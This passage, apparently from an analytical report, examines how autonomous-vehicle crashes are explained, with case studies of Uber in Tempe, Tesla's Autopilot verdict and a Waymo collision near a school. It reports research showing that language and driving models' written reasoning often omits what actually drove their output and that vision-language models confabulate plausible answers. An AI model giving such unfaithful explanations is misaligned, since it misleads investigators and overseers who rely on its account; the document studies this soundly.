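Here f is the driving model, x′ is the altered input, and d measures how much x′ differs from the original input. The smallest change may consist of scattered pixel changes that no camera would record, so engineers usually need to restrict the search to realistic changes, such as thicker fog or a closer vehicle.

Several counterfactuals about the same crash can be true. In a replay of the Cruise crash, correcting either the misclassification of the collision or the map error might have changed what the car did. Deciding which error mattered more also requires judging what the system should have been able to do.

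A replay also needs the original software and inputs. If a company reruns a crash on a newer release and the car brakes, the result is evidence only of how the newer release behaves.

### Written reasons

Some driving models generate written reasoning before they produce a path, such as "a cyclist is ahead, so slow down". This text is easier to read than a highlighted image. But the model may have slowed down for another reason, such as a tendency to slow on narrow streets, and produced a sentence that happens to fit.

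*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its plan. The researchers trained vision-language models on driving questions and answers built from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator. Removing information about the car's own motion and its navigation instructions greatly reduced the planning scores, while removing the written reasoning changed them only slightly. The researchers proposed that the reasoning was a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

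That result concerns average planning scores, so the reasoning might still affect planning in a few unusual scenes, which are the ones investigators care about. The result is still a good reason not to treat the text as a record of the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test on general-purpose language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

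Newer models have replaced both models, and answering questions is different from driving, so the percentages do not transfer to cars. The same experimental design would still work, though. Researchers could add a billboard showing a stop sign to a recorded drive and leave everything else unchanged. If the car brakes only in the altered version, the billboard caused the braking, and they can check whether the written reason mentions it. They would exclude drives on which the car also brakes without the billboard.

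### Conditions the model never recognised

Even an explanation that fully matches a model's reasoning can omit the cause of a crash. If the model does not recognise fog, its reasoning won't identify fog as a factor, and a faithful explanation might be "the lane is clear, so maintain speed". The language-model monitor that relied on an object detector's descriptions had the same problem.

Models may also fill such gaps with plausible text. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, in 17 settings that included clear images, degraded images and no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing. An explanation such as "slow down for traffic ahead" suits many streets,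 so an investigator cannot take it as proof that the model detected any traffic.

For this reason, investigators need logs from monitors that do not depend on the driving model. The table shows how they could combine the two after a crash in which recorded images confirm fog.

| Model's written reason | Independent monitor | Likely explanation to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions fog | Reported fog | The system recognised the fog but drove on |
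| Does not mention fog | Reported fog | The warning did not reach the driving model, or the model did not use it |
| Mentions fog | No report | The monitor's threshold was too high, or the model guessed correctly |
| Does not mention fog | No report | Neither recognised the fog |

The monitor has to be independent of the driving software, so Tesla's degradation detector, which shares its cameras with that software, would not qualify. A rain sensor, a map or a weather service would be more suitable because its failures would have different causes from the cameras' failures. The monitor should store its scores as well as its alarms. A score just below the alarm threshold suggests that the threshold setting was the problem, while a score near zero suggests that the monitor could not detect the fog at all. All the logs need a common clock, since an error of two seconds could make a late warning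 appear early.

A message sent during the event can be better evidence than an explanation generated afterwards. Before driving on, the Waymo car in Austin sent a query about whether it had detected a school bus with active signals, which shows that its software had identified that possibility. When neither the driving model nor the monitor leaves such a record, the investigator has only the raw sensor data, and the 7 seconds of images that the UN rules require may begin too late.

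## How do operating limits shape the explanations given after a crash?

People may agree on every entry in a car's log, including one showing that the car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, and still disagree about who is responsible for her death. Companies, investigators and courts usually explain a crash in one or more of four ways, and the system's operating limits affect how convincing each explanation is.

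| Explanation | Whom it makes responsible | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user took the system outside its limits | The driver or safety operator | A limit that existed before the crash and that the user could have known, and a reason to think that observing it would have prevented the crash |
| Nobody could have foreseen the event | Nobody, or a third party such as a pedestrian | The developer's hazard analysis, and how often its vehicles had already met similar events |
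| The system failed within its limits | The manufacturer or fleet operator | The ODD in force at the time, and records of what the system detected and did |
| A human would have done no better | Nobody, or whoever created the danger | A stated standard of human driving, and a reason for starting the comparison where it starts |

More than one can be true of the same crash. A driver may misuse a feature that the manufacturer should have restricted, for example.

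"Unforeseeable" often means only "rare". If an event happens once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet it about five times a year, so its operator has to plan for it. The claim that a human driver would have done no better can be true even when the system malfunctioned. If a fault delays a very fast system until it reacts no sooner than a person, comparing the two will not reveal the fault.

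Four questions help to test any such account:

1. Did anyone exclude the condition in writing beforehand?
2. Could the vehicle sense the condition?
3. Did it?
4. Did its response lower the risk?

If the company wrote the exclusion only after the crash, it is an excuse rather than an operating limit. If the exclusion already existed and the vehicle could sense the condition, the company has to explain why the system kept operating in it. The third question distinguishes a failure to detect something from a failure to act on it, and the fourth identifies responses that make matters worse, as Cruise's pullover did.

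### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the limits Uber had set for its tests in the area. The cars could drive themselves at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, but not on highways. Uber excluded heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow, but not darkness. The system would switch on only along a mapped route, and the safety driver had to enforce the weather limits. On the night of the crash, the road was dry, the street lamps were on and the car was travelling at about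 44 mph, so the test was within every limit.

The software predicted where objects would go partly by assigning them goals. For example, it assigned a car in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

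| Time before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
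| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though the sensors had followed her most of the way across the road.

When the system did recognise the emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the safety driver to take over. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The system did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

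The earlier confusion probably mattered more than the suppressed braking. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² for the last 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact point would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit still in place, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

Uber could not plausibly have argued that the event was unforeseeable. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing between junctions and were trained for such crossings. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

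Much of the public blame fell on Vasquez. Police determined that she had been watching a television programme, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The NTSB found that her phone had streamed video for the whole trip and that she looked down for nearly a third of it, including most of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time, so a human could have done better than the machine in this case. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

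The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so this order is not a ranking of guilt, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

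Vasquez could have prevented the crash, but replacing her with another lone operator would have left much of the risk. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video that would have shown phone use. The NTSB also cites research showing that people watch an automated system less carefully the more reliably it works.

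Uber later changed the software so that it allowed for people crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and no longer suppressed braking. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that engineers could fix the problem, although Uber ran the test itself and knew the scenario in advance.

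### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial. Card Sound Road has two lanes, no central divider and little lighting. Tesla told owners in the manual that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" with a fully attentive driver, but the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads. The software capped cruise control at 45 mph away from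 highways and limited-access roads.

McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the speed cap and raised the speed to 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to its ODD. Tesla accepted their definition of an ODD, which matched SAE International's, but called it incomplete because at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system. It had given the NTSB much the same answer. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) added that more than 70 car models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, used a geofence. The Cadillac was designed for hands-free driving on mapped roads, whereas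 Autopilot followed lane markings and was meant to be used with hands on the wheel. Tesla also argued that a geofence would have deprived drivers of a safety feature.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with the manual. If Autosteer made two-lane roads safer, Tesla had no obvious reason to tell owners to use it only on other roads. If it didn't, restricting it would hardly have made them less safe. The 45 mph cap also shows that the car could already distinguish this road from a limited-access highway, so Tesla had the information it needed for at least a basic restriction. Tesla's best reply may be that "highway" can include two-lane roads, but then the written limit would be a poor guide for drivers.

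Tesla had a stronger argument about causation. McGee knew the junction and had stopped there dozens of times. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

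The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. He testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, though he also accepted that he was responsible for driving safely. Tesla's system had recorded some evidence that he relied on it too much. It had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could restore Autopilot by putting the car in park and then back into drive. The jury had to judge whether he would have reached for the phone if he had been doing all the steering himself.

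Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Emergency braking at the time was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and Tesla said the software that detected the parked Tahoe was only collecting data and had no connection to the brakes. This argument compares the car with other cars instead of with a human driver. It is a reasonable defence of the braking, since Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the car was made, but a weaker defence of the missing road restriction, because the Cadillac showed that a manufacturer could build one.

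In June 2025 the judge allowed the design-defect claim to go to trial, noting that an injury can have more than one legal cause. In August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla was ordered to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The law school's commentary interprets the verdict as support for the theories that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and that it should have monitored drivers better. The split in fault does not show how much weight the jury gave each theory.

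The result also depended on who sued. If McGee had been injured and sued, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states. The two bystanders had never agreed to any operating limits and could not have observed them.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla had argued in its post-trial motion that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In November it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

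### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

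The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight. Nothing suggests that the street was outside the car's ODD, and a child running out near a school is foreseeable, so the dispute is about how well the car drove.

Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference is important if it is correct, because a car at 6 mph has 18% of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the approach speed but does not give a speed at impact.

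The description fits NIEON, a reference driver that Waymo's researchers have published. The name is short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", meaning that this imaginary driver is sober, alert and already looking towards the danger. The model uses data on human reactions to estimate when such a driver would respond to a surprise, and then simulates the braking or steering. The standard is demanding in one respect, since real drivers are often tired or looking at something else.

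The model's main weakness here is its assumption, implied by Waymo's phrase "in this same situation", that the human would also have approached at 17 mph. If both drivers brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the whole difference between the impact speeds of 14 and 6 mph comes from the car reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner. The table below assumes that the human responds after 1 second and the car after 0.7, and that the girl appears 8.9 m ahead. Waymo has not published these values. They are chosen so that the first row reproduces its two impact speeds.

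| Approach speed | Human, responding after 1 s | Car, responding after 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1 m short |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.5 m short | Stops 3 m short |

Approaching 2 mph more slowly would help a human driver almost as much as reacting as fast as the car. At 12 mph, the human would avoid the collision even with the slower reaction. The girl came from the car's left and the right side of its front hit her, so she had already crossed most of its path. A car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

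A careful driver might well have slowed down. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during the normal drop-off period. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). At 17 mph, the car was under the 25 mph limit at the crash site, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The new UN rules compare automated vehicles with a competent and careful driver, which is a higher standard than attentiveness alone.

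Waymo could answer that many people drive past schools at more than 17 mph, and it may be right. To test that, researchers could measure how fast people drive on the same street at drop-off time, then run the model with those speeds. They would also need Waymo's recorded data, because the company operated the car and calculated the comparison. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### The four questions applied

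The operating condition at issue is a person crossing outside a crosswalk in the Tempe crash, the type of road in the Key Largo crash, and a child running out near a school in the Santa Monica crash.

| Question | Tempe | Key Largo | Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone exclude the condition in writing beforehand? | No | Yes, in the manual, though in loose terms | Apparently not |
| Could the vehicle sense it? | Yes | Yes, well enough to apply a speed cap | The girl, only once she emerged; the school area, earlier |
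| Did it? | It detected her but never recognised a pedestrian | Yes | Waymo says it detected her at once; how it treated the school area is unknown |
| Did its response lower the risk? | Barely | The speed cap could have, but McGee overrode it; Autosteer stayed on | Yes, by braking; whether it should have slowed earlier is open |

The Tempe crash is the clearest case of a system failing within its stated limits, and its supervisor was also not monitoring it. In Key Largo, the driver did use the system outside its written limits, but the car had enough information to prevent this. The Santa Monica crash cannot be explained by the system leaving its operational design domain (ODD), and whether it counts as a failure depends on the standard of driving investigators choose.

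The answers depend on which condition is chosen. If the condition in Key Largo is taken to be the parked Tahoe instead of the road, the car detected it and did nothing useful. Anyone who uses the questions should therefore name the condition before answering them, since a company could otherwise pick whichever one makes its system look best. The questions also do not measure how much the conduct of the people involved matters, such as Vasquez watching a video or McGee speeding.

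### Can an ODD shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish (2019) examines, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, despite having had limited knowledge or control. Koopman makes a related criticism of US injury law, which he thinks protects manufacturers by placing the blame on drivers who supposedly should have taken the wheel. He and a lawyer have proposed changing the law, according to AutoVision News.

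A manufacturer can write a strict operational design domain (ODD) into the manual but leave the feature available everywhere. Customers get a more useful product, and the manufacturer can cite the limit if one of them crashes. Narrowing the written ODD also puts more crashes outside it, so a company could improve its apparent safety record without changing its software.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone only partly fits the two older cases, because Vasquez and McGee both behaved badly and had more control than Elish's description suggests. Vasquez had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and McGee was pressing the accelerator. But Uber and Tesla had each designed a system that relied on a person to stay alert, and each had reason to expect that some people would not. The jury's 67–33 split is one way to hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible.

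One reply is that no machine can be safe without stated limits. Crane manufacturers print the maximum load on the crane, and people don't see this as evading responsibility. Without an ODD, engineers would not know what to test, regulators would not know what they were approving, and drivers could not tell when to take over. Tesla also argues that no car can be foolproof and that large verdicts will discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla's appeal on similar grounds (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

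Limits are necessary, but that does not settle who should enforce them. Many cranes have a device that stops them from lifting too much, because operators misjudge loads. A car that can recognise an unsuitable road could similarly enforce the limit itself, so a manufacturer that leaves this to the driver should have to defend that design choice. Where the car cannot recognise the condition, as may happen with thin fog, a clear warning may be the best available protection.

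Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that existing definitions of safety assume human supervision, and that a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own operational limits. A robotaxi company therefore gains little by pointing out that a flooded road was outside the ODD. It may be more tempted to call the event rare. In a presentation, Koopman (2024) asks whether losses from "rare" events should be acceptable, and who is responsible for negligent driving when there is no human operator to blame.
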